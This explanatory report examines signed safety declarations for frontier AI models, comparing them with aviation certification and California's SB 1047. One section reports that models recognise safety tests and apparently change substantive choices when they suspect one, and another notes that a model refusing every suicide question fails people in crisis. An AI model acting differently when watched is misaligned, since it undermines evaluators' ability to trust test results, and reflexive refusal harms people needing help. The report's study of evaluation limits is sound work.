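# Signed safety declarations by AI developers before deployment, when safety standards are unsettled

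## What a safety attestation is, and what makes a standard unsettled

A safety attestation, or declaration, is a signed statement by a named person or organisation that a system is fit for a stated use. Manufacturers, engineers and operators sign them for cars, bicycle helmets, lifts and aircraft, usually shortly before the product goes into service. Policymakers and companies now discuss using them for artificial intelligence, above all for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A helmet maker attests that a helmet meets a written standard, but no one has written a standard that settles whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. A person who signs for a frontier model must therefore be vouching for something other than compliance with such a standard.

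An attestation has three parts: a claim definite enough that it could turn out false, a named person who signs it and answers for it, and a consequence for somebody if it is false, such as a fine, a lawsuit, a lost licence or a prosecution. Without that consequence, a reader has little reason to trust the signed statement more than an advertisement.

### What an attestation is not

In an attestation, a company states its own finding that its product meets a standard, whereas a certificate records a regulator's finding. American carmakers attest that each car meets federal safety standards by fixing a label to it. In Europe, a government authority must certify each new type of car before the maker may sell it.

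A pledge is a promise about future conduct. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the companies would take the accord's steps voluntarily, including working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Such a pledge can have effects, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cited the accord when announcing employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. But the executives did not state, by signing, that any particular model was fit for use, so a company that drops the plan breaks a promise without having made a false statement about a product.

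A product warranty is a promise to repair, replace or refund. A carmaker that offers one for five years knows that some gearboxes will fail within the five years and has priced them in, and the failures do not make the warranty false. (Contract lawyers also use "warranty" for a statement of fact that one party guarantees. In that sense an attestation can be a warranty.)

The system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, comes closest to an attestation in its content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's capabilities and a wide range of safety tests. In such a document, the developer moves from reporting test scores to making claims about release or the remaining risk. Samadi's *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (2026) traces this step through several developers' reports. Such a claim would be an attestation if a named person signed it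 and answered for it. System cards usually carry no such signature, and readers often have to guess which sentences the company would stand behind if challenged.

"Attestation" has a separate meaning in computer security. In cryptographic attestation, a chip computes a fingerprint of the software on a machine and signs it with a secret key, so that a remote user can check which program is running. This can prove that a server is running a specific version of a model, but not that the version is safe, and no person takes responsibility for the attestation.

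### Three kinds of claim

A *conformity claim* is a statement that a system meets a written standard: "This helmet meets the US federal standard for bicycle helmets." A *process claim* is a statement that somebody carried out specified steps: "We drop-tested a sample from every production batch and kept the records." A *fitness claim* is a statement that the system itself is safe enough to use: "This helmet is safe enough for a child to ride to school in."

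A laboratory can test the conformity claim by putting the helmet on the test rig. An inspector can check the process claim by asking for the records, although that claim may be true of a bad helmet. The fitness claim is the one that parents care about, and it is the hardest to test, because a child may be hurt in a helmet that was safe enough or ride for years without a fall in one that was not. To decide whether the signer did wrong, somebody has to ask what the signer knew and whether the judgment was reasonable.

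Manufacturers can comfortably sign a declaration of conformity when a regulator has already decided what is safe enough. Under the American helmet standard, a laboratory fits the helmet to a dummy head, drops it onto steel anvils and measures the peak acceleration inside, which may not exceed 300 times the acceleration of gravity. The manufacturer only has to show that the helmet meets that limit. Critics object that the test leaves out the twisting of the head in a crash, but a standard can be settled without being perfect, as long as signer and reader agree on what the signature means.

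### How a standard comes to be unsettled

A standard is unsettled when something the helmet maker relies on is missing. For example, if nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable, the laboratory can measure an acceleration of 250 times gravity but has no limit to compare it with.

Sometimes the limit exists but no test measures the risk. Suppose a rule required helmets to prevent 95% of deaths from head injury. Every maker would know the target, but no drop test could show whether a new helmet met it.

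Finally, experts may dispute which test is valid. If the helmet passes one laboratory's test and fails another's, the maker can choose the first laboratory and still sign that the helmet passed. To a reader who rejects that laboratory's test, the statement is only a process claim that a test took place and produced a certain result.

In any of these situations, a developer cannot make a conformity claim about safety in the sense that gives such claims value, because signer and reader share no standard for the product to conform to. A company can write its own standard and declare that it meets it, which has some use because outsiders can hold the company to its text. But the company chose the limit and can move it, so the declaration is only as reliable as the company's own judgment of acceptable risk, which makes it indirectly a fitness claim. An AI developer can also declare conformity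 with narrower standards, such as those on information security, but this does not establish whether the model is safe.

So an honest signer can either limit the attestation to a process claim ("we ran these tests and held these reviews before release") or make a fitness claim based on personal judgment ("I consider this model safe enough to release").

### No agreed level of risk for frontier AI

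Safety standards for frontier AI are unsettled in all three ways. Developers set their own thresholds in safety frameworks, which are their published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to deploy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists updates to two of the company's thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons. The report expresses its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. It describes expected harm from known misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, as "low", and severe and pervasive unknown misalignment as "very unlikely". A reader could accept both judgments and still not know whether the risk is low enough to be acceptable.

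A biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model, shows the gap more clearly because the company had plenty of numbers. Expert teams worked on research scenarios with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its higher biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, two careful people can sign opposite statements based on the same results, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

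There is also disagreement about whether to count absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the danger a model poses, while marginal risk is the danger its release adds when competitors already offer something similar. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's current framework as aiming for candour about models that pose absolute risk but add little marginal risk. Such a model can look acceptable by its marginal risk and alarming by its absolute risk, so a signed declaration is ambiguous unless it specifies which measure it uses.

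### No test that measures the risk

Safety tests for AI, usually called evaluations, give a model questions or scenarios and score its responses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company cannot test a model in every possible environment and therefore relies on proxies, meaning tests and observations in more constrained settings. OpenAI considers how well these proxies carry over to unfamiliar situations a central research question. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, called the situation "a mess" and said the problem is growing, because each step from a single model to a larger system to several interacting agents adds new sources of variation to the results.

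Anthropic relies on safety tests when it releases models. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published in November, explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on "a set of evals someone built", and that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that results can shift with the order of the answer options. The company also warned against counting refusals. A model that declines every question about suicide gets an excellent refusal score but fails to help a person in crisis. Testing with single questions is also misleading, because people who want harmful information tend to work up to it over several messages.

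These remarks come from a company trying to improve its tests, and better design can fix some of the faults. But Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* had already made the same underlying complaint in 2023, describing many existing evaluations as limited indicators of a model's capabilities or safety.

A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated behavioural audits and found that the model's awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

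It is hard to predict how a model's behavior will change when it suspects a test. OpenAI found that models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. If testers knew that their scores were always too high, they could allow for it, but an error is much harder to correct when its direction is unknown.

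### No agreement on which tests are valid

Specialists also disagree about what the existing results show. Anthropic concluded, with moderate confidence, that its model Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would raise the risk. Redwood Research has published an argument that the evidence for such conclusions is weak, because neither capability tests nor auditing games strongly support the reliability claims on which Anthropic relied. In an auditing game, investigators try to find a flaw that colleagues have planted in a model. The same criticism extends to METR's risk assessments, so outsiders disagree with each other as well as with developers.

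Even a test that everyone accepts can give different results at different settings. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that readers should interpret any estimate of a model's hacking ability in light of the computing budget behind it. A test run on a small computing budget may understate the danger. No common rule fixes the budget, so the claim "the model passed our cyber evaluation" is incomplete unless it states the budget used.

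Evaluators also lack common rules for their work with developers. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it got four for OpenAI's Astra model, NPR reported.

The evaluators who make these complaints also defend the tests. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has. Mallen sees "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks to pursue some very long-term goal. In OpenAI's study, the models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. The tests therefore seem better suited to comparing models than to judging a single model on its own, which a pass mark requires.

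### Why the British institute does not call models safe

The UK's AI Security Institute has access to unreleased models but has declined to declare them safe. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice", that its evaluations were not comprehensive assessments, and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". Looking back on its first year, the AI Safety Institute repeated that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed the safety of a particular model. In a discussion of outside testing, the AI Security Institute explained that the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification.

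The position appears to hold in 2026. In a written answer in April, available in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister described the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions and said it had tested over 30 models. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reported that the institute does not approve or ban models. Neither source repeats the 2024 wording, but both suggest that the institute has not begun to certify.

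The institute would also be in a poor position to withhold approval, because it cannot insist on seeing the models. It has no legal power to make companies hand them over, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, and depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the Mythos 5.1 model (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

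The institute gives no warranty that its feedback is accurate, and it disclaims responsibility for the decision to release a model. A developer that cites the institute's tests beside its own signature is therefore adding a claim about process, that the institute examined the model.

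## How aviation uses signed declarations

Unlike the British institute, which will not certify an AI model, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) routinely certifies aircraft, and it relies heavily on statements that other people sign. Before an airliner carries passengers, its designers, builders, mechanics, dispatcher and captain have all vouched for something, though hardly any of them for anything as broad as "this aircraft is safe".

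### One airliner and its signatures

The manufacturer of a new airliner needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. Under section 21.20 of the federal aviation rules (eCFR, Part 21), the manufacturer must show the FAA how the design meets every applicable requirement and provide "a statement certifying that the applicant has complied with the applicable requirements". The signer of this conformity claim relies on the company's drawings, calculations and test reports, and on the requirements being the right ones.

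Under Section 21.21, the FAA must find for itself that no feature makes the airliner unsafe for its category, and the manufacturer does not have to state that the aircraft is safe. Only applicants for some very simple aircraft, with at most four seats and an unpressurised cabin, must certify that nothing makes the design unsafe for its intended use, and the FAA must still make the same finding independently.

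A manufacturer with a production certificate must ensure that every aircraft it presents for approval conforms to the approved design and "is in a condition for safe operation". The company names an accountable manager, who has authority over all production and must confirm that the procedures in the quality manual are in place. The manager cannot inspect every part, and so relies on a quality system that covers suppliers, the calibration of measuring tools, a test flight for each aircraft and records kept for at least five years.

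The definition of "airworthy", which FAA lawyers quote in a legal interpretation, also pairs conformity with fitness. It requires that an aircraft conform to its type design and be in condition for safe operation. An aircraft built exactly to its design can fail the second requirement because of a cracked windscreen, and one that flies well can fail the first because it contains an unapproved part.

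Once the aircraft is in service, mechanics sign for it after maintenance. Part 43 of the rules, in the eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records*, requires an entry that describes the work and carries the signature and certificate number of the person who approves it. The signature counts as approval to return the aircraft to service "only for the work performed". A mechanic who signs after replacing a wheel is therefore making a claim about the wheel, not the engines. It is mostly a process claim that somebody did the job satisfactorily, and the mechanic bases it on approved instructions and on having seen the work or its results.

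Airlines follow a fuller version of this rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) lists four things that an airline's release must certify after maintenance:

- The work followed the airline's manual.
- An authorised person inspected every item that needed inspection and found the work satisfactory.
- No known condition would make the aeroplane unairworthy.
- The aircraft is in condition for safe operation "so far as the work performed is concerned".

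The statements about the manual and the inspections are process claims. The other two concern fitness, but one covers only what people know ("no known condition"), and the other covers only the work performed. A more recent copy of the rule, *14 C.F.R. § 121.709*, has the same wording. An airline may state in its manual that a mechanic's signature stands for all four claims, so the mechanic need not write them out.

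The last declaration before a scheduled flight is also the broadest. The eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* requires the captain and an authorised dispatcher to sign "only if they both believe that the flight can be made with safety". Section 91.7, the eCFR's *Civil aircraft airworthiness*, also requires the captain to determine whether the aircraft is "in condition for safe flight" and to discontinue the flight if it becomes unairworthy. These claims of fitness rest on personal judgment, much like the one an AI developer would have to make. But the captain signs for one aircraft on one route in known weather. The captain has no means of checking the strength of the wing and does not need to, because engineers and the FAA assessed it years earlier.

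### When the rules do not cover the design

If a novel or unusual design feature makes the existing aviation standards inadequate, section 21.16 directs the FAA to write special conditions for that product that establish "a level of safety equivalent to that established in the regulations". The manufacturer must then show that it complies with both the special conditions and the ordinary rules, so its signature is still a claim of conformity.

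The Boeing 787 shows both the value and the weakness of this method. Existing rules did not deal adequately with the large lithium-ion batteries Boeing planned to use, so in 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for them. Among other things, the design had to prevent a battery from heating itself uncontrollably. Boeing satisfied the FAA that the design complied, and the aircraft entered service in 2011. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston, and nine days later another failed on a flight in Japan. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours by then.

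A regulator can settle what a signer must show and still accept weak evidence for it. The FAA set a reasonable target for the Boeing 787's battery, but it accepted Boeing's analysis, which assumed that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to its neighbours. The FAA later grounded the fleet until Boeing had redesigned the battery and its enclosure.

Some aircraft have no suitable set of rules to amend. Section 21.17(b), in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, covers special classes such as airships and gliders. For these, the FAA may combine the appropriate parts of its other standards or adopt new criteria that it finds provide an equivalent level of safety. It has used this provision for electric air taxis, which take off vertically like helicopters and cruise on wings like aeroplanes. In 2024, after publishing drafts for comment, it issued final airworthiness criteria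 for designs by the American manufacturers Joby and Archer.

The FAA makes the difficult judgment about what is safe enough and puts it in writing before anyone signs. Competitors, pilots and the public can object to the draft criteria. A signer at Joby can then state that the aircraft meets the final criteria without deciding alone how safe an air taxi should be.

### Software and the substitute for a reliability test

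Software poses a different problem, because the safety target is clear but no practical test can show that a program meets it. Regulators want a failure that could destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which they interpret as about one failure per billion flight hours. No one can fly a test aircraft long enough to observe such a rate.

The aviation industry uses DO-178C, a software standard that RTCA, an American standards organisation, published in 2011. The FAA accepts it as a way to gain approval for software. Engineers assign each program a level based on what would happen if it failed, from Level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where failure would have no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, with 71 at Level A and 26 at Level D.

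Much of the required work is tracing every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. At Level A, the developer must also test the individual conditions in the software's logic. For example, if the software raises panels on the wing only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has set a lever, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For many Level A objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking. At the end, the developer writes a summary of the work and declares compliance with the standard.

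That declaration is formally a conformity claim, but its content is almost entirely about process. RTCA did not attach a failure rate to any level, and a developer that completes all 71 objectives has not measured its program's reliability. People accept the process as a substitute for that measurement because they have long experience of aircraft whose software went through it or its predecessors. The process can also pass a program with bad requirements, because it checks the program against those requirements.

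Machine learning disrupts this arrangement because nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line. Training produces a large set of numbers, and engineers cannot trace any one of them to a requirement. The fine-grained logic tests also become far less informative, because a few inputs may run all of a network's code without showing how it will respond to the next one.

Regulators have responded to the problem by adding requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed "learning assurance", which requires a developer to justify its choice of training data and to show that the data represent the conditions of use and that the trained model performs well on cases that were not in its training data. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules and guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation. The consultation ran into February 2026, so European manufacturers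 began 2026 without a final text to declare compliance with.

In a parallel effort, two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint group in 2019 to write a process standard for machine learning in aviation, which SAE numbers ARP6983. The group concentrated on models that developers train in advance and then freeze, leaving aside systems that continue to learn in flight. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also treats those two kinds of system separately. Until a regulator accepts a finished standard, a manufacturer gains little by declaring compliance with it. These efforts cover aircraft components with specified functions, which is a much narrower problem than covering a general-purpose model that both answers chemistry questions and writes software.

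### Declarations with less government review

The FAA scrutinizes airliners most heavily. For small recreational aircraft, it has relied far more on manufacturers' own declarations, and the results make this perhaps the most useful aviation case for anyone designing an AI attestation.

In 2004 the FAA created a category of light-sport aircraft, mostly simple two-seaters. The FAA does not approve their design or production. Industry committees write consensus standards, the FAA accepts them, and the manufacturer signs a statement of compliance for each aircraft. The eCFR's *Issue of a special airworthiness certificate for a light-sport category aircraft*, in the version in force until July 2026, required the manufacturer to declare that the aircraft met the named standard, that it had tested the aircraft on the ground and in the air, and that it had determined the aircraft to be "in a condition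 for safe operation". In the same signed statement, the manufacturer promised to correct safety problems later and to open its facilities to the FAA on request. The FAA still inspected each aircraft before issuing its airworthiness certificate, but it did not check the engineering behind the statement.

When an FAA team visited 30 facilities to examine that engineering, most could not fully support their claims to meet the standards, AVweb reported. The team found the companies cooperative and keen to build safe aircraft, according to AOPA's *LSA audit standards could address issues in FAA report*. But the FAA's *Light-Sport Aircraft Manufacturer Assessment* (2010) concluded that the agency should reconsider relying solely on manufacturers' statements when it issued certificates.

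Some statements had more serious problems than poor documentation. HeraldNet's *FAA warns sport-plane makers to stop evading rules* reported that the FAA had found certain US firms presenting themselves as the manufacturer of aircraft built entirely or mostly abroad. These firms could not guarantee that the aircraft met the standard because they had not controlled the construction. The agency warned that it would not license aircraft from makers that broke the rules, and it followed its assessment with a policy notice, *Issuance of Special Airworthiness Certificates for Light-Sport Category Aircraft* (2012).

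In 2009, however, the FAA's administrator, Randy Babbitt, said that accident rates for factory-built light-sport aircraft were comparable with those in the rest of general aviation, FlightGlobal reported. So a product can be acceptable even when the signed declaration for it is badly supported. Perhaps the manufacturers built the aircraft better than they documented them, or perhaps the aircraft were simple enough to be safe despite some carelessness. The accident record alone does not show which explanation is right, but it gave the FAA a reason to repair the system instead of abandoning it.

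The FAA addressed this problem in July 2025 with a rule called MOSAIC. The rule opened the light-sport category to larger and more varied aircraft, including rotorcraft, and its parts on aircraft certification took effect a year later. The FAA's *MOSAIC Rule Frequently Asked Questions* describe two new duties. Employees who judge whether an aircraft complies must be trained to do so, and the person who signs the statement must be trained and certified on the requirements for issuing it.

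The government still does little checking. Manufacturers must audit themselves, outside audits are voluntary, and the FAA may audit the first aircraft of a new model if it has the resources. The agency advises buyers to ask manufacturers for their training records and audit reports, which shifts some of the checking to people with much less expertise. It also invites anyone who suspects a false statement of compliance to report it to a hotline, anonymously in most cases.

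The changeover is a small example of how an unsettled standard can limit what companies sign. In January 2026, the committees had not finished the new standards. The Light Aircraft Manufacturers Association, a trade group, told its industry in a notice that no manufacturer could yet comply with the new design rules and that it was premature for any of them to call an aircraft MOSAIC compliant (LAMA, 2026). A company could say only that its aircraft met the eligibility limits. Manufacturers could begin to declare compliance in July, when the FAA accepted the main standards (Kitplanes, 2026). The agency had still not accepted a standard for designating aircraft as having simplified flight controls, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards*, so no manufacturer could yet make that claim. Companies did not substitute standards of their own for the missing ones.

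The FAA wants to use a similar method for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Operators have needed case-by-case exemptions for such flights, which a proposed rule, Part 108, would make routine. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) describes the proposal as performance-based, meaning it specifies results and leaves companies some freedom in how to achieve them. Under the August 2025 draft, a drone manufacturer would submit a declaration of compliance with FAA-accepted consensus standards instead of obtaining a type certificate.

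AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final rule has been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and that the FAA has until 7 December to issue it. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reported that the agency had already missed a presidential deadline in February, and that a Transportation Department official blamed part of the delay on wanting to avoid rules that new technology would soon make obsolete. Drone companies wanted certainty so that they could raise money. AI regulators face the same choice, since a detailed standard gives the signer something definite to declare but may describe outdated technology.

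### The Boeing 737 MAX

The worst recent failure of aviation's system occurred in the part that is supervised most closely. Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS responded to false readings from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

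Boeing had added the MCAS software because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres. The software could originally act only in a narrow range of high-speed conditions. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail surface by about 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6.

Boeing did much of the checking itself. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to private parties, and since 2009 Boeing had held an authorisation under which selected employees acted on the agency's behalf. Boeing still paid these employees while they judged whether its designs complied. The FAA kept more of the MAX work for itself at first, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans, including the one that covered MCAS, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

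In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The group did not learn that the MCAS software could now operate at low speed. It left MCAS out of its report on the aircraft, and the manuals and training for US airline pilots omitted it too. Other Boeing employees had told the FAA officials responsible for judging the design about the wider range, so the agency had the information, but the group deciding on training did not.

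A second omission concerned how quickly pilots would react. Investigators for the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that crews would respond within about four seconds. According to the committee, several of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but none reported it to the agency.

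MCAS did what its requirements specified. Process assurance, which traces code to requirements, would not have revealed that the requirements themselves relied on one sensor and on the crew reacting unrealistically quickly. The signatures on the design were only as sound as that assumption about the crew, which few of the people relying on the signatures had examined.

Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in the 2021 settlement, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted the one technical pilot prosecutors charged, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against the company at the government's request. In most places, penalties for deceiving a regulator are heavier in aviation than in AI, but it still proved hard to hold an individual responsible for what a large company failed to tell the regulator.

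Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. It must approve each of the manufacturer's employees who acts on its behalf, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work. Congress kept delegation, presumably because the FAA could not have hired enough engineers to do the work itself.

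The agency has since slowly returned some of Boeing's authority. It had stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. Workers at the factory had opened the panel and closed it without refitting four bolts. Boeing had no record of the job, and a chain of signatures doesn't protect against work that is never recorded.

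On 29 September 2025, the FAA began allowing Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. This lets the FAA compare the two sets of inspections and frees some inspectors to watch assembly, where the bolts went missing.

### How well the analogy fits AI

People who propose attestations for AI often cite aviation, and some of its practices would carry over. An AI developer could limit each signature to the work the signer performed, as aircraft mechanics do, or ask two people to sign only if both believe the release is safe. But most of the value of aviation's signatures comes from three things outside the signatures themselves.

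Aviation regulators can base rules directly on failure data. Under the eCFR's ETOPS provisions, which cover twin-engine airliners that fly far from any airport, manufacturers generally report in-flight engine shutdowns every month. For an aircraft approved to fly up to three hours from an airport, they must work to keep the worldwide average at or below 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. For longer distances the limit is 0.01. The FAA's *MOSAIC Fact Sheet* likewise cites "20 years of safety data" to justify looser rules for light-sport aircraft. AI developers have incident reports and enormous records of use, but they lack an agreed unit of exposure like the engine-hour and an agreed way to count failures. For the catastrophic harms that most worry people, they also have no history from which to calculate a rate.

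The comparison between aviation and AI is more mixed on stability of design. The FAA certifies a type of aircraft, and a manufacturer that changes it substantially enough must apply for a new certificate. Thousands of similar aircraft then build up a record over decades. AI has one advantage, which is that a developer can copy a model exactly, whereas no two airliners leave the factory quite identical. But the same model can behave differently when a customer connects it to new tools or gives it new instructions, and a frontier model may have a successor within months. Developers are usually asking someone to sign for the next model before they have learned much about the current one in use.

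The biggest difference is in the regulator's ability to supply a missing standard. In the air taxi case, the FAA had to find criteria "equivalent" in safety to rules it already had. It knew roughly how safe passengers expected an aircraft to be and had to apply that expectation to an unfamiliar machine. An AI regulator has no such baseline. Before it could write the equivalent of a special condition for a frontier model, it would have to decide how much risk of a severe biological or cyber attack is acceptable, a question that developers and their critics have not settled.

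An AI agency would also need the legal power to enforce its demands. The FAA can refuse a certificate and keep an aircraft on the ground, while the British institute cannot require a company to hand over a model. Legal power would not be enough by itself, as the MAX showed. The FAA had the authority, decades of experience and a written standard, but it still depended on Boeing's engineers to tell the right officials what the software did. An AI agency would probably depend on developers even more, at least at first, because much of the expertise is in the companies it would regulate.

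A manufacturer can fly a new aircraft design for research and development without declaring that it meets a finished standard. It does so under an experimental certificate, which lasts three years unless the FAA sets a shorter period. An AI developer that releases a model to a small group of testers is doing something similar, but the developer usually sets the limits on the release itself and decides when to lift them.

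## What AI laws and agreements ask developers to declare

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires an officer of an AI company to sign a statement that a frontier model is safe. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have come close, but the governor vetoed it. The American laws that followed require developers to publish their safety rules and summaries of their risk assessments. The EU has passed a law requiring signed declarations, but only for AI systems with particular uses, such as screening job applicants. Of these measures, a voluntary EU code now comes closest to asking frontier developers to declare a model safe. Under the code, a company explains to regulators why it considers its model's risks acceptable.

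### SB 1047 and the threat of perjury

California's bill SB 1047 applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. An April version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required the developer of such a model to file an annual certification "under penalty of perjury" that it had complied with the bill's duties, which included being able to shut the model down promptly. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would receive and review the certifications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024).

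The early drafts also contained a bolder declaration. A developer could avoid most of the duties by determining that its model would not have a hazardous capability, even allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for later modifications, according to the text reproduced by LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service. The drafters first called this a "positive safety determination" and then renamed it a "limited duty exemption". Under either name, the developer would have been making a claim about the model itself, including how other people might later modify it. A developer that claimed the exemption had to certify its reasons, again under penalty of perjury.

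The Senate passed the bill with the perjury clause still in it, by 32 votes to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). Opponents then made the clause one of their main targets. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, argued that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Brookings (2024) published a reply arguing that opponents had misrepresented the meaning of perjury, among other points.

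In California a person commits perjury by wilfully stating something that he or she knows to be false, so the bill's defenders were right that an officer who honestly misjudged a model would have committed no crime. The perjury clause was therefore less dangerous to honest officers than opponents claimed. But it would probably have deterred careless officers less than supporters hoped, because some false certifications are hard to prosecute under this rule. If an officer certifies that the company can shut a model down after engineers have told the officer that it cannot, a prosecutor has evidence that the officer knew the statement was false. If the officer certifies that a model will stay well short of a hazardous capability, the prosecutor has to prove what the officer privately believed about a question on which experts disagree.

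Anthropic objected to the bill on different grounds. In a letter of 23 July 2024, reported by the Los Angeles Times (2024), the company asked the legislature to focus on holding developers responsible for catastrophes they cause, and to drop the bill's provisions for enforcement before any harm has occurred. A state that acts only after a catastrophe can still use a signed declaration as evidence, but it cannot act on a false one before the model causes harm.

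Wiener amended SB 1047 in August. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, presented the changes as the product of talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Fortune (2024) reported that lying to the government would now bring a civil penalty instead of a criminal one. Developers would submit statements without the threat of perjury, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, although the final text still created a nine-member board to approve regulations.

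The signature itself survived. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the text that both houses passed at the end of August, required an annual "statement of compliance", signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior officer and sent to the state's attorney general. It had to include at least:

- an assessment of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon
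- an assessment of the risk that following the company's own safety protocol would not be enough to prevent them
- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the testing behind the statement and the contact details of any outsiders the officer relied on.

The second item is unusual because most declarations of conformity imply that compliance means safety, while this officer would have had to state in writing how far compliance might fall short of it.

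The statement was in form a conformity claim, since the officer declared compliance with a section of a statute. But that section also prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, so the officer was also declaring that the model's risk was not unreasonable, which is a fitness claim. The bill did not quantify unreasonable risk. For the related duty to take reasonable care, courts were to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, but were to treat none of these as conclusive.

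The officer could also have signed after release, because the first statement was due within 30 days after the developer first released the model or used it beyond training and testing. An airline captain, by contrast, signs before take-off. The developer had to assess the model and put safeguards in place before release, but the public could have been using it for a month before the officer signed.

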